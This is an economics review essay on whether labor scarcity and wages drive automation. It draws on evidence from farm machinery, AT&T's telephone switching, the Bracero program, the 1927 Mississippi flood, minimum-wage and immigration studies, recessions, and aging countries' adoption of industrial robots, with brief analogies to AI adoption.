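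David's threshold is also sensitive to how long a reaper lasted. He assumed ten years; if it lasted only five, the 1850 figure rises from 46 acres to 82.

Neither version accounts for a farmer who could not find harvest hands at all. Like the fruit grower with no pickers, that farmer could have justified buying a reaper on a much smaller farm, and wage figures would not show how often this happened.

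### Tractors and farm wages

Tractors spread slowly too. American farms still had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920, and the number of tractors grew fastest after 1940. Calculations like David's suggest that many farmers without tractors should have bought them. Sally Clarke estimated that in 1929 the Corn Belt had one such farmer for every farmer who owned a tractor.

Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that farmers were right to wait before switching to tractors. The quality-adjusted price of a tractor fell steeply until the mid-1920s and changed little afterward, so if price alone had driven adoption, it would have boomed in the 1920s. Real farm wages, however, were flat from 1910 to about 1930, fell by half between 1930 and 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Because horses needed more labor than tractors did, they became expensive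 to keep using only when wages rose.

Manuelli and Seshadri built a model in which farmers can rent any machine, so farm size does not limit adoption. They used actual wages, prices and interest rates, along with estimates of tractor quality. The model reproduced the slow start and later surge in tractor use, and traced the decline of horses reasonably well. Wages explain only part of this pattern, because tractors also kept improving, which gave farmers another reason to wait.

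A close fit shows that wages, prices and quality could have produced the delay in tractor adoption on their own, but it doesn't rule out other obstacles. In *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, Gross emphasizes what early tractors could do, arguing that they spread quickly in the few kinds of work that suited them and more widely once manufacturers had made them versatile. The Depression is also hard to interpret, because collapsing farm wages made tractors less worthwhile at the same time as farmers had less money to buy them.

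The model takes wages as given and uses them to measure labor scarcity, so it cannot explain why labor became expensive after 1940. It does suggest that a machine can be on the market for decades and then spread fast when wages change, even if its price falls little further.

### Telephone operators at AT&T

AT&T, the dominant American telephone company for most of the twentieth century, had few of the usual reasons to delay automation. It had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and was testing automatic switches in the 1900s. Yet it did not install its first dial telephones until 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. Mechanical switching was invented in 1889, and Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) report in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that AT&T took almost ninety years from then to replace its last local operators.

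The need to reorganize explains much of the early delay. Operators connected calls by hand, and AT&T had built the rest of its business around them, including its equipment, prices, billing and dealings with customers. The company had to change many of these other activities, and adapt mechanical switches to its own needs, before it could remove the operators. Feigenbaum and Gross contrast this with standalone tasks, such as washing clothes, which a machine can take over without changing anything else. They expect many uses of AI to require reorganization like AT&T's.

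AT&T's need for workers grew with its network. A thousand subscribers can make about 500,000 connections, and ten thousand can make about 50 million. Switchboards in big cities became bottlenecks and service got worse. By the 1920s AT&T had the largest workforce in the country, and more than half of its workers were operators. According to Feigenbaum and Gross, the company aimed more to slow the growth of its costs than to cut the cost of the calls it already handled. Labor was scarce in the sense that AT&T needed ever more workers, although the supply of workers had not shrunk.

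Pay and labor relations may have affected the timing. In April 1919, seven months before the Norfolk exchange opened, operators across New England went on strike and won a raise. But AT&T had been working on the technology for years by then, so the strike can at most have strengthened an existing case for adopting it.

Automation also did not depend on a continuing shortage of applicants. Feigenbaum and Gross report in *Answering the Call of Automation* that AT&T replaced operators in more than half of the American telephone network between 1920 and 1940. The Depression slowed the work, but it continued during the 1930s, when mass unemployment meant the company could easily have found women to hire.

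After that, the size of the exchange mattered most. Automatic switching was profitable where it relieved a crowded switchboard, which small towns didn't have. AT&T automated small-town exchanges only as the equipment improved and the towns grew, finishing with Santa Catalina Island, off the coast of California, in June 1978.

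## Natural experiments on farms that lost their workers

Farmers sometimes lose much of their workforce because of a flood or a new immigration law. Neither depends on which machines are on sale, so what farmers do next is better evidence about the effects of labor scarcity than a comparison of high-wage and low-wage countries. Economists have studied three such events in the United States: the immigration quotas of the 1920s, the Mississippi flood of 1927, and the 1964 end of a program that brought in Mexican farm workers. Researchers measure scarcity in these studies by how many workers a place lost, or how heavily a place or crop had relied on workers who left or stopped coming, not by vacancies or pay.

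### The end of the Bracero program

From 1942 to 1964, agreements between the United States and Mexico let American employers hire Mexican workers, called braceros, for a few weeks or months at a time. At the program's height in the 1950s, farmers hired almost half a million a year. The Kennedy administration believed that braceros held down the pay of American farm workers, and in March 1962 it sharply raised the wage that farmers had to offer braceros. The Johnson administration ended the program in December 1964. About 180,000 braceros had come that year.

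Farm wages were rising across the country in 1965, including in states that had never had braceros, though the Secretary of Labor credited the new policy for the increase. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) used the government's farm surveys to compare states. In six of them, including California and Texas, braceros made up more than a fifth of seasonal farm workers in 1955, and about a third on average. If losing braceros raised pay, wages should have risen fastest in those six states.

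After the braceros left, wages grew at about the same rate in the six states that had relied on them most as in states with few braceros, and slightly faster in states with none. Clemens and colleagues calculate that losing 30 percent of seasonal workers should have raised wages by about 12 percent if farms could change nothing else, and by about 3 percent if they could buy more equipment but not switch methods or crops. Their estimates of the actual effect are slightly below zero and, allowing for the usual margin of error, rule out a rise of more than about 2 percent for a loss of that size.

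Americans did not take the jobs either. The number of domestic seasonal farm workers rose slightly in the hardest-hit states from 1964 to 1966, but the same happened in states without braceros. The Department of Agriculture reported two years later that neither growers nor state employment offices had managed to recruit replacements. Few braceros seem to have stayed on illegally, so the farms did lose the labor. Mexican records show 179,298 leaving for the United States in 1964 and 179,535 coming home, and border arrests barely rose over the next several years.

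### Crops with a machine and crops without one

Tomato picking employed more braceros than any other job. Harvesting machines had been available since the late 1950s and roughly doubled what each worker could pick, but few growers used them at first. Clemens and colleagues show that machine harvesting in California, which grew most of the country's tomatoes, jumped as soon as the braceros left. There was no similar jump in Ohio, where growers had never employed more than 74 braceros at a time.

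Only these two states have yearly figures, and Ohio's growers may have had other reasons to wait. But the timing in California is hard to explain without the loss of workers, since the machine was already several years old.

Growers of lettuce, celery, asparagus, strawberries and pickling cucumbers had no comparable machine. They could make small changes, such as when lettuce growers cut their fields less selectively and used more machinery to pack the heads. Even so, in the states that had relied on braceros, output of all five crops fell relative to other states and stayed down.

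| Crop | Seasonal work done by foreign workers, 1964 | Machine for the main hand task | Output where farms lost braceros, relative to other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 26% | Yes | Small, brief fall |
| Cotton | 4% | Yes | Small, brief fall |
| Sugar beets | 20% | Yes, but it needed new seed | Larger, longer fall |
| Lettuce | 55% | No | Large, lasting fall |
| Celery | 32% | No | Large, lasting fall |
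| Pickling cucumbers | 27% | No | Large, lasting fall |
| Asparagus | 19% | No | Large, lasting fall |
| Fresh strawberries | 14% | No | Large, lasting fall |
| Citrus | 22% | No | Fell after 1962, before the program ended |

These figures compare states, so they may overstate the national loss. Farmers in other states may have grown some of the lettuce that California farmers stopped growing.

Mechanical thinning of sugar beets depended on better seed. Farmers already harvested beets by machine but mostly thinned and weeded the young plants by hand. Thinning machines had existed for two decades, but they worked poorly until seed companies offered varieties that did not come up in clumps. About 40 percent of farms had mechanized the task when the program ended. In 1964 the president of the American Society of Sugar Beet Technologists said the demand for faster progress was "being thrust upon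 us" by the coming loss of workers.

The history of cotton picking is evidence against attributing too much mechanization to labor shortages. Machines picked 8 percent of American upland cotton in 1950 and 78 percent by 1964, while farmers could still hire braceros. A mechanical picker had been technically feasible since the 1920s but became practical for many farms only in the 1940s, once they had chemical weedkillers, suitable cotton gins and taller plants whose bolls opened more evenly. After 1964, mechanization went further in states that had relied more on braceros, but the end of the program can explain at most the last fifth of the shift to machine picking.

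### Flat wages and the cost of labor

Even if wages did not rise, cost may have been part of the reason growers bought machines, along with the shortage of pickers. Once a machine is on sale, its price limits what a farmer will pay for workers. Farmers who reach that limit switch to the machine instead of bidding wages up. Clemens and colleagues explain the flat wages with a model of this kind, in which some farmers pick by hand and others by machine.

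In a hypothetical valley, farmers grow 1,000 acres of tomatoes. Picking an acre takes four workers by hand, or one worker plus $300 in machine costs. If each worker earns $100 for the harvest, both methods cost $400 an acre, so farmers use both. Then 900 of the valley's 3,100 workers leave.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 3,100 | 2,200 |
| Acres picked by hand | 700 | 400 |
| Acres picked by machine | 300 | 600 |
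| Pay per worker | $100 | $100 |

A farmer who offered $101 to keep a hand crew would pay $404 an acre, compared with $401 for the machine. So farmers don't raise their offers, and they switch another 300 acres to the machine. They make all of those purchases based on cost, yet a researcher looking at pay would see no change.

Where no machine can do the picking, the value of the crop limits how much farmers can pay pickers. If an acre of lettuce earns $440 after other expenses, the farmer can pay four pickers at most $110 each. If pay rises by more than a tenth, farmers plant something else or leave the land empty.

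The wage surveys also recorded only the going rate in each area. The full cost of hiring one more crew can be much higher, as it was for the fruit grower.

These findings do not prove that growers mechanized because of cost. Wages would also have stayed flat if tomato growers could find no pickers at all and bought machines to save the crop, and Clemens and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out other explanations. The 1962 rule made braceros more expensive without taking them away, but California's growers switched to machines in large numbers only after the braceros had gone. This timing suggests that losing the workers, or fearing an unpicked crop, mattered more than the higher required wage, but the evidence is weak because the harvester was also newer and less familiar in 1962.

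### New inventions after the braceros left

The tomato harvester already existed when the program ended. To find out whether the shortage also led to new machines, San counted American patents for harvesting and mowing technology for 16 crops from 1948 to 1985, assigning each patent to the first crop mentioned in its text. For each percentage point of a crop's seasonal work that foreign workers had done in 1964, patents rose by an extra 3.3 percent after the program ended. A crop that had relied on foreign workers for 20 percent of its labor would therefore have almost 40 percent more patents than one that had relied on them for 10 percent.

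San also found that the effect varied by type of farm work. It was large for harvesting, which took about half of the labor on a typical crop, but unclear for preparing the soil, which took about 15 percent. This fits Acemoglu's theory, since inventors of labor-saving machines have the most to gain where there is the most labor to save.

With only sixteen crops, one or two unusual ones could shift the result. San's counts allow a rough check. Foreign workers had done at least 14 percent of the seasonal work on ten of the crops and less than 4 percent on the other six.

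| Crops | Patents, 1948–1964 | Patents, 1965–1985 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten that relied more on foreign workers | 227 | 557 | 2.5 |
| Six that relied little on them | 876 | 803 | 0.9 |
| The same six without cotton | 382 | 525 | 1.4 |

Cotton accounts for a good part of the gap. Cotton patents fell from 494 to 278, perhaps because machines already picked most of the crop. Without cotton, the gap is smaller but still present.

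Some crops fit the pattern badly. Grape patents rose from 13 to 124, although foreign workers had done only 3 percent of the work. Sugarcane's 47 percent foreign labor share overstates how hard the crop was hit, since Clemens and colleagues note that most of those workers were not Mexican and so were not directly removed by the end of the program. San partly deals with this by measuring how much each crop's foreign share changed between 1964 and 1965, which gives a somewhat smaller but still clear effect. Using distance from Mexico as an instrumental variable gives a larger one. It seems fairly certain that patents rose more in the affected crops, but the figure of 3.3 percent is much less certain.

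The increase peaked three to four years after the program ended. That is fast for a new machine, and San suggests that some inventors had nearly finished designs and needed only a "nudge" to complete or patent them. Those early years therefore show how quickly inventors can finish a machine that is almost ready, but are weak evidence of how long it takes to develop one from scratch. Patenting in the affected crops stayed high for at least 15 years, however, which a stock of nearly finished designs could hardly explain.

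A severe labor shortage did not always lead to many inventions. Foreign workers had done more of the work in lettuce than in any other crop, but inventors patented only 16 lettuce-harvesting inventions from 1965 to 1985. Patents also don't guarantee a usable machine. Asparagus patents rose from 12 to 39, while asparagus output fell in the states that had lost their workers.

San found that, despite the new technology, farmland in the bracero states lost value in the counties most exposed to the end of the program relative to less exposed counties, and that the loss lasted into the 1980s. If machines had already been more profitable than braceros, pushing farmers to use them should not have lowered land values. The shortage seems to have made growers adopt methods that cost more than the labor they had lost, but less than the labor they could still get.

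### Slower change after the Mississippi flood

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Much of this was cotton country, where Black laborers and sharecroppers (who were paid a share of the crop) worked for white landowners. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) studies what landowners did after many of these workers left.

The workers left because of both the flood and how landowners treated them. The Red Cross housed almost half of the Black population of the flooded areas in refugee camps and put local authorities in charge, which in practice meant powerful planters. Guards beat people who tried to leave, and planters could apply to have their workers sent back. Many families went north instead. The flood had already forced them from their homes, so moving was easier than before, and they no longer trusted planters to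 protect them from violence.

Hornbeck and Naidu studied 163 cotton-growing counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee, using census figures from 1900 to 1970. They compared counties in the same state that looked similar before the 1927 flood but flooded to different degrees. Between 1920 and 1930, the Black share of the population fell by 14 percent in flooded counties relative to the others, and it remained lower through 1970. Individual census records show that Black residents of flooded counties were also about 14 percentage points more likely to leave their county during the 1920s.

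This was a loss of low-paid workers more than of workers in general. White people moved in, and the total population hardly changed. Hornbeck and Naidu therefore treat the flood as an event that made labor more expensive, although they have no county wage records to confirm it. Some landowners did face a shortage of people. In November 1927 an engineering journal reported that most families had left the worst-hit districts, where "farm-machinery salesmen have been busy".

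Mechanization still took decades. Landowners first replaced the mules and horses that had drowned. By 1930, the value of farm machinery in flooded counties had recovered relative to the other counties. By 1940 it was well ahead, and the gap kept growing until 1970. Tractors spread more slowly. Flooded counties had an estimated 0.04 extra tractors per farm in 1940, 0.17 in 1954 and 0.62 in 1970.

Cotton picking explains much of the delay. A tractor could plow and plant, but landowners needed large crews to pick the crop by hand until mechanical pickers spread after the Second World War. Many hired workers by the year to have them at harvest, so a machine that reduced the work in spring saved them little money. Similarly, an AI system that takes over half of a job may save an employer little if the other half still needs as many people at the busiest time.

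The gap in equipment between flooded and unflooded counties widened over time, which suggests that landowners were not simply replacing machines destroyed by the flood with better ones. If they had been, investment would have jumped at once, and the other counties would have caught up as their own equipment wore out. Hornbeck and Naidu also found no similar change in counties near other large southern rivers, which had not flooded. The evidence from the 1930s is the most convincing, because by the 1950s and 1960s so much else was changing in the South that the flood's effect is hard to isolate.

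Landowners fought to keep the old system. One of the country's largest cotton companies set up its own refugee camp and moved its workers by special train. If buyers had expected machines to make farms more profitable, land values in the flooded counties should have jumped, but they did not. Like the growers who opposed the end of the Bracero program, these landowners could have bought more machinery earlier but preferred cheap labor.

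### Farms, mines and cities under immigration quotas

Congress restricted immigration from Europe in 1921 and again in 1924. About 800,000 Europeans a year had entered the United States in the early 1910s, and by 1929 the limit was 150,000 a year. The quotas mainly reduced immigration from southern and eastern Europe, so an area where most immigrants were Italian lost many more newcomers than one where most were German. In *The Effect of Immigration Restrictions on Local Labor Markets*, Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues (2021) used this difference to compare 460 local areas. Because the quotas affected farms, mines and factories at the same time, the study shows how the response to a shortage depends on what employers can use in place of the missing workers.

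Farmers could buy machines, since gasoline tractors had recently become practical for growing grain. Farmers in the areas that lost more immigrants moved land from hay and corn into wheat, which needed more machinery and less labor. They also spent less on hired workers. The census did not count tractors until 1925, so this is indirect evidence that farms mechanized. Abramitzky and colleagues cite two other studies with more direct evidence that slower immigration sped up mechanization on American farms in this period.

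Farms did not lose value, unlike those in the bracero states, possibly because tractors were already close to paying for themselves and farmers lost little by switching to them early.

Mine owners had no such option, because miners still did much of the drilling, blasting and loading by hand in 1920, and most of the machines that could replace them arrived in the 1940s. In 1900, 41 percent of mining workers were immigrants. In states that lost more immigrants, mines appear to have closed, and the remaining ones had less capital per worker. These figures cover whole states, so they are less precise than those for farms. Mining companies' spending on supplies and machinery per production worker rose by 24 percent between 1919 and 1939, and then by 800 percent between 1939 and 1954.

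Mines therefore responded much as lettuce growers did four decades later. When workers became scarce, employers mechanized sooner if a machine was on the market or nearly ready. If there was none, they mostly produced less. Tomato growers who were short of workers adopted harvesters almost at once because the engineering was done, while landowners in the flooded cotton counties had to wait about twenty years for a practical picker. AI may follow the same pattern. A hospital that cannot hire enough staff might quickly adopt software that writes up doctors' notes but close beds because no machine can do the nursing.

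City employers found other workers, so they neither mechanized nor cut back. Per 100 residents, about 2.6 other people moved into a city area for every 1.5 recent European immigrants it lost. Most were Americans from elsewhere in the country, and about a quarter came from Canada, Mexico and the Caribbean, which had no quotas. Factories in these areas did not add more machine power per worker than factories elsewhere. Wages at these factories may have risen slightly, which would help explain why people came. Employers facing a shortage have little reason to automate if they can recruit from somewhere else, as British care providers have recently done by hiring abroad.

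## Natural experiments with wage increases, immigration and recessions

The farm studies could not fully separate higher labor costs from difficulty in hiring. Other events come closer to changing only one of the two. A higher minimum wage makes workers more expensive without reducing the number available. Immigration can add workers without lowering wages if unions or laws keep pay steady. A recession brings more applicants for each job and usually holds pay down.

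If only wages affected automation, these events would have different effects than if only unfilled vacancies did.

| Event | Pay | Hiring | Automation if only wages matter | Automation if only unfilled vacancies matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher minimum wage | Rises | Same or easier | More | Same or less |
| Low-skilled immigration, flexible pay | Falls | Easier | Less | Less |
| Low-skilled immigration, fixed pay | Same | Easier | Same | Less |
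| Recession | Stagnates or falls | Easier | Same or less | Less |

### Minimum wages and industrial robots

American states can set their own minimum wages, so factories a few miles apart may have different minimums. Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots*, used these differences to study manufacturers from 1992 to 2021. They found that a 10 percent increase in the minimum wage made a firm about 8 percent more likely to adopt robots. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*, reports that the data covered about 240,000 firms and that the researchers identified adopters by their first robot imports. When they compared only firms in neighboring counties on either side of a state border, the increase in likelihood was 8.4 percent.

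These percentages are relative to a base rate, so if 100 of every 10,000 factories would have bought robots anyway, 108 would do so after the wage increase. The data also leave out companies with more than one site and foreign robots bought from an American dealer. But the border comparison is good evidence about the effect of wages, as distinct from labor scarcity, because employers on both sides draw on much the same workers. If people cross the border for better pay, hiring gets easier on the higher-wage side, which is also the side that automates more.

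Fan, Hu and Tang (2021), in *Labor costs and the adoption of robots in China*, compared neighboring cities in different provinces and found that higher minimum wages had a negligible effect on robot adoption from 2004 to 2007 but a much larger one afterward. The adoption rule would explain this. If a robot does an hour's work for $3, a 20% raise makes it cheaper than a worker who earned $2.80 an hour, but not cheaper than one who earned $1. But China also strengthened its labor law in 2008, so the effect may have been smaller in the earlier years because employers ignored minimum wages more often.

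Larger firms tend to respond more. Freeman (2020) studied Chinese robot imports from 2001 to 2012 and found bigger effects in large firms and in industries with a lot of routine work. When Turkey raised its minimum wage by 33.5 percent in 2016, manufacturers as a whole did not adopt significantly more robots, but medium-sized and large ones did. A small workshop may have too little work to justify a robot at any plausible wage, just as the farmers with too little grain could not justify a reaper.

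### Minimum wages and routine jobs

*People versus machines* (Lordan and Neumark, 2018) looks at automation more broadly than robots. It studies American workers with no more than a high school education from 1980 to 2015. It classifies a job as automatable if it was in the third of jobs with the most routine tasks, which are the easiest to write out as instructions for a machine. About 30 percent of these workers' jobs were automatable by this measure.

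Lordan and Neumark found that a 10 percent increase in the minimum wage reduced the automatable share of low-skilled jobs by 0.31 percentage points. The share fell by 0.73 points in manufacturing and by 1.3 points among manufacturing workers aged 40 and over. They found no clear effect in retail, where 40 percent of low-skilled jobs were automatable.

Lordan and Neumark's data record jobs but not machines, so an employer who got rid of routine jobs might have automated them, sent them abroad or closed the department. They found no further effect after about two years and took this as a sign that firms invest quickly, but employers who cut jobs without buying anything could produce the same pattern. When they allowed each state to follow its own long-term trend, most of the estimates were no longer statistically significant. They argue that this check removes too much of the genuine variation.

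They also cite a study by Daniel Aaronson and Brian Phelan, who found that minimum wages led to job losses in routine mental work but not in routine manual work. This finding is hard to reconcile with large effects in factories and almost none in shops. Both studies find that routine jobs are vulnerable to higher minimum wages, but they differ on which ones.

A higher minimum wage can also discourage automation. Downey (2015), in *Partial Automation*, points out that technology often simplifies a task without eliminating the worker, so the employer still needs a less skilled person to use it. Suppose a firm could replace a bookkeeper who costs $30 an hour with a clerk who earns $15 and software that costs $8. Switching saves $7 an hour. If the minimum wage rises to $20, the saving drops to $2, and at $22 it disappears. For the same reason, AI that lets beginners do experts' work could spread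 more slowly where beginners' wages are high.

### Wages and automation patents

Higher wages also encourage companies to invent new machines. *Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) studied 3,236 firms that patented automation machinery between 1997 and 2011. Many of these firms sell equipment abroad, so the wages that matter to them are the ones their customers pay. Hémous and colleagues estimated those wages for each firm using data from 41 countries, giving more weight to countries where the firm had previously patented.

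When low-skilled workers' wages rose by 1 percent, firms filed 2 to 5 percent more automation patents about two years later. Their other machinery patents hardly changed, so they probably weren't just inventing more of everything. A rise in skilled workers' wages had the opposite effect, probably because factories need skilled people to work with automated equipment. The effect might be different for AI that replaces skilled workers.

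Wages can rise because customers' sales are growing, and growing sales would increase demand for machines anyway. Hémous and colleagues therefore compared firms from the same country that sold to different foreign markets, and controlled for business conditions in those markets. They argue that the remaining wage differences came mostly from regulation or from changes in the supply of workers. Their case for an effect of labor costs is good, but it doesn't separate wage rises that governments imposed from wage rises that came from scarcity.

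Their separate test of minimum wages comes closer to isolating the effect of price. Across 22 countries, a 10 percent higher minimum wage led to about 20 percent more automation patents. The result is weaker when they use only foreign minimum wages. The Cato Institute has published similar findings for American states, where minimum-wage increases led to more automation patents but not more patents of other kinds.

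The effect on invention can grow over time because inventors build on each other's work. Hémous and colleagues simulated a permanent 10 percent fall in skilled pay relative to low-skilled pay, and the share of machinery patents that involved automation rose by 4.3 percentage points. More than half of this increase came from firms building on earlier inventions. A wage increase can therefore keep speeding up automation even after firms have bought all the existing machines they want.

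### California's fast-food wage

In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. Industry groups had predicted that restaurants would replace staff with ordering kiosks. In a study described by CalMatters (2026), the economics lecturer Stephen Owen and students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, visited more than 100 outlets. They reported more kiosks, mobile ordering and AI at drive-throughs, along with shorter hours for staff.

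Owen's study relied mainly on interviews with restaurants. Michael Reich, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that owners had a motive to blame the law and that nobody checked their answers with workers (Stocktonia, 2026). The study also needed a comparison with restaurants in other states, where chains were installing kiosks too.

*Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube 2026) used official employment records and found little change in the number of jobs. The estimates range from a 2.9 percent loss to a 2.6 percent gain for every 10 percent increase in pay. This makes it unlikely that kiosks replaced many workers in the short run, though restaurants may have installed them and moved staff to other tasks.

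Dube also found that workers left their jobs much less often, so restaurants had fewer vacancies to fill. If unfilled jobs were the main reason for installing kiosks, the law should have slowed their spread.

The effect on jobs may have been small partly because the law raised costs by less than the headline figure suggests. Truthout reports a Berkeley estimate that average pay rose by 11 percent and restaurants' total costs by about 3 percent, half of which they passed on to customers. *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) finds that restaurant prices rose by 3.3 to 3.6 percent relative to other states, and suggests that changes in how fast-food restaurants produce meals were one likely reason. Those changes could include automation, but price data cannot show whether restaurants installed kiosks or shortened their menus.

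### Immigrants in factory regions

In a 2011 study of American manufacturing, Ethan Lewis tested whether an influx of workers slows automation. Immigrants with little schooling settled in some cities much more than in others. His main result, as Acemoglu and Restrepo summarize it, was that metalworking and equipment plants adopted more automation technology in cities that received fewer of these immigrants between 1980 and 1990.

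Immigrants choose where to live, and they may prefer cities where factories are hiring rather than automating. Lewis dealt with this by using where earlier immigrants had settled to predict where newcomers from the same countries would go. The results can still be biased if the cities that attracted immigrants decades ago also had industries that were slow to automate for other reasons.

A German policy removed most of immigrants' choice about where to live. About 2.5 million ethnic Germans moved to Germany from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union between 1990 and 2006, and most took low-skilled jobs. From 1996 most West German states assigned new arrivals to regions by quota. Anyone who moved away within three years lost welfare benefits. *Labor supply and automation innovation* (Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler, 2024) compared patents in 127 regions that received different numbers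 of these immigrants.

Danzer and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent increase in a region's low-skilled workforce lowered the share of patents involving automation by 3.3 percentage points, from an average of about 27 percent. For a typical region, this meant about 2.5 fewer automation patents a year. Other patents did not fall. More people were working and more were looking for work, but the researchers found no systematic effect on wages, perhaps because unions and regulation strongly influenced German pay.

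The fall was mostly in large manufacturing companies and in patents for production methods, which firms often develop for their own factories. This makes sense because the local labor market matters more to a company that invents a machine for its own use than to one that sells equipment worldwide.

The effect was largest in the fourth year and then faded toward zero, although the number of new arrivals was also falling. Danzer and colleagues report that it appeared only where labor markets were tight, but this is not strong evidence for the role of scarcity. The notes to their results define tight markets as those with above-average unemployment, the reverse of the usual meaning, and the difference between tight and slack regions is not statistically significant.

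### Automation in recessions

Recessions should slow automation according to both explanations. Yet several economists have found that routine work disappears faster in recessions than at other times.

Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu showed, in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, that almost all of the decline in routine jobs in the United States since the mid-1980s happened around recessions. Employers had rehired for such jobs after earlier recessions, but not after those of 1991, 2001 and 2008. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, studied tens of millions of online job advertisements. In cities that the 2008 recession hit hardest, employers began asking for more skills and were still doing so at the end of 2015. The change was greatest in routine office jobs and coincided with more investment in equipment.

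One explanation is that reorganizing costs less when business is slow. Suppose a factory must close for 30 days to install a production line that would save $200,000 more than it costs. In good times the closure loses the factory $10,000 in profit a day, or $300,000 in total, so the owner waits. In a recession it loses only $2,000 a day, or $60,000. The new line is then worth installing even if lower wages cut the net saving to $180,000.

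Recessions also pressure managers to cut costs. A company that is losing money may make changes that its managers or staff would resist in better times, and if it can't easily lower pay, it may cut jobs instead. Neither explanation requires workers to be scarce. AT&T, for example, kept replacing operators throughout the Depression.

Alternatively, machines may have had little to do with these job losses. Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan (2015) pointed out that many middle-skill workers are in construction and manufacturing, where sales fall sharply in any recession. Alicia Modestino, Daniel Shoag and Joshua Ballance found that employers ask for more skills simply because they can be choosier. Requirements rose, for instance, in places where many soldiers came home from Iraq and Afghanistan and looked for work. Employers' choosiness does not easily explain Hershbein and Kahn's finding that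 requirements remained high in 2015, when unemployment had fallen to about 5 percent, or the extra investment.

Evidence from outside the United States gives less support to the idea that recessions speed up automation. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2017) studied 71 recessions in 17 countries and found that employment in industries with more routine work, or more exposure to robots, had not recovered more slowly in recent decades. In *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023) found that French firms tended to import robots after a period of growth. Hémous and colleagues found no consistent link between automation patents and the business cycle.

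These findings are compatible if firms buy machines when they have money and lay off workers when sales fall. A factory might install robots during a boom, keep its staff because orders are rising, and then not replace those who leave in the next recession. Dating the automation from employment figures would then put it several years too late. Employment figures would also be a poor guide to how fast AI is spreading, since a firm can adopt it long before cutting any jobs.

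### Whether scarcity matters apart from wages

The comparisons across state borders show fairly clearly that a wage increase can speed up automation even when workers are no harder to find. It is less clear whether scarcity speeds up automation other than by raising wages.

A rough way to test whether scarcity affects automation only through wages is to divide the change in automation by the change in wages. If it does, the ratio should be similar whether wages rose because of a law or because workers were scarce. Hémous and colleagues calculated this ratio for Lewis's cities and found that a 1 percent rise in low-skilled pay relative to skilled pay went with 3.6 percent more automation. That is within the 2 to 5 percent range they found for patents, so scarcity seems to add little beyond its effect on wages. But the calculation depends on several assumptions, and their figure for minimum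 wages alone is only about 2 percent.

Germany's Hartz labor market reforms of 2003 to 2005 suggest a larger role for the supply of workers. The government cut long-term unemployment benefits, made temporary work easier and improved job placement, which made low-skilled workers cheaper and easier to hire. Hémous and colleagues compared foreign equipment makers that depended on the German market to different degrees. Automation patents grew by about 27 percent less between 2005 and 2010 for a firm with a tenth of its market in Germany than for a firm with none.

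The fall in wages alone should have produced a much smaller difference. Low-skilled pay in Germany fell by about 12 percent relative to skilled pay, compared with the rest of the world. For a firm with a tenth of its market in Germany, this changes its customers' average labor costs by only 1.2 percent, which should reduce its automation patents by about 3 percent. Hémous and colleagues consider the two results consistent, but they compare the 27 percent with the effect of the full 12 percent wage change. Easier hiring may explain some of the gap. The financial crisis, which began during the same period, may also explain some of it, although other machinery patents did not fall in the same way.

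The arrival of the ethnic Germans provides the most direct evidence that the supply of workers matters separately from wages, because automation patents fell while wages stayed the same. But labor may still have become cheaper in ways that pay statistics do not record. The newcomers had a reputation for working hard, and many were overqualified for their jobs. If they produced more for the same pay, the effective wage fell. Companies with more applicants could also spend less on recruitment and overtime, reducing the total cost of labor without changing the hourly wage.

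## Comparisons of aging countries and their use of industrial robots

Wage laws and waves of immigration can change a labor market within a few years, but aging takes decades. Some countries have aged much more than others. South Korea, Germany and Japan have aged quickly and use many industrial robots, while the United States has aged more slowly and uses fewer. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo tested whether this pattern holds more widely and whether aging is the cause.

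In this research, labor scarcity means having fewer people of the ages that usually do factory work, relative to older people. The measure does not include job vacancies, so a country can age by this measure even while its employers fill every job.

### Counting older people and robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo measure aging as the ratio of people aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55, whom they call "middle-aged." In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, there were on average 45 older people for every 100 middle-aged ones in 1990. The United Nations forecast that this figure would reach about 76 by 2025. The measure covers the whole population, including retirees.

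The robot data end in 2014, but Acemoglu and Restrepo use the expected change in this ratio up to 2025. A robot lasts about 12 years, so a company buying one has to consider how easily it will find workers later.

The data come from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body that surveys robot suppliers, and cover 60 countries from 1993 to 2014. Japan is missing because the federation counted other specialized machinery there as robots until 2000. The average number of robots per thousand industrial workers rose from 0.63 to 3.47 across all 60 countries, from 0.87 to 5.05 in the half that were aging faster, and from 0.40 to 1.90 in the other half.

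### How much aging explains

Aging alone accounts for about 35 percent of the variation between countries in how many robots they added. A rise of 10 in the number of older people per 100 middle-aged people was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, which is large compared with the average increase of about 3.

Between 1990 and 2025, the ratio was expected to rise by 51 points in Germany and by 28 in the United States. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat this as a difference of roughly 20 points, enough for about three extra robots per thousand workers. If the United States had aged like Germany, the gap in robot adoption between the two countries would have been half as large. The share of the gap that aging explains is uncertain. It is about 80 percent when countries with more manufacturing get more weight, and Acemoglu and Restrepo put it at 40 percent in slides from 2019.

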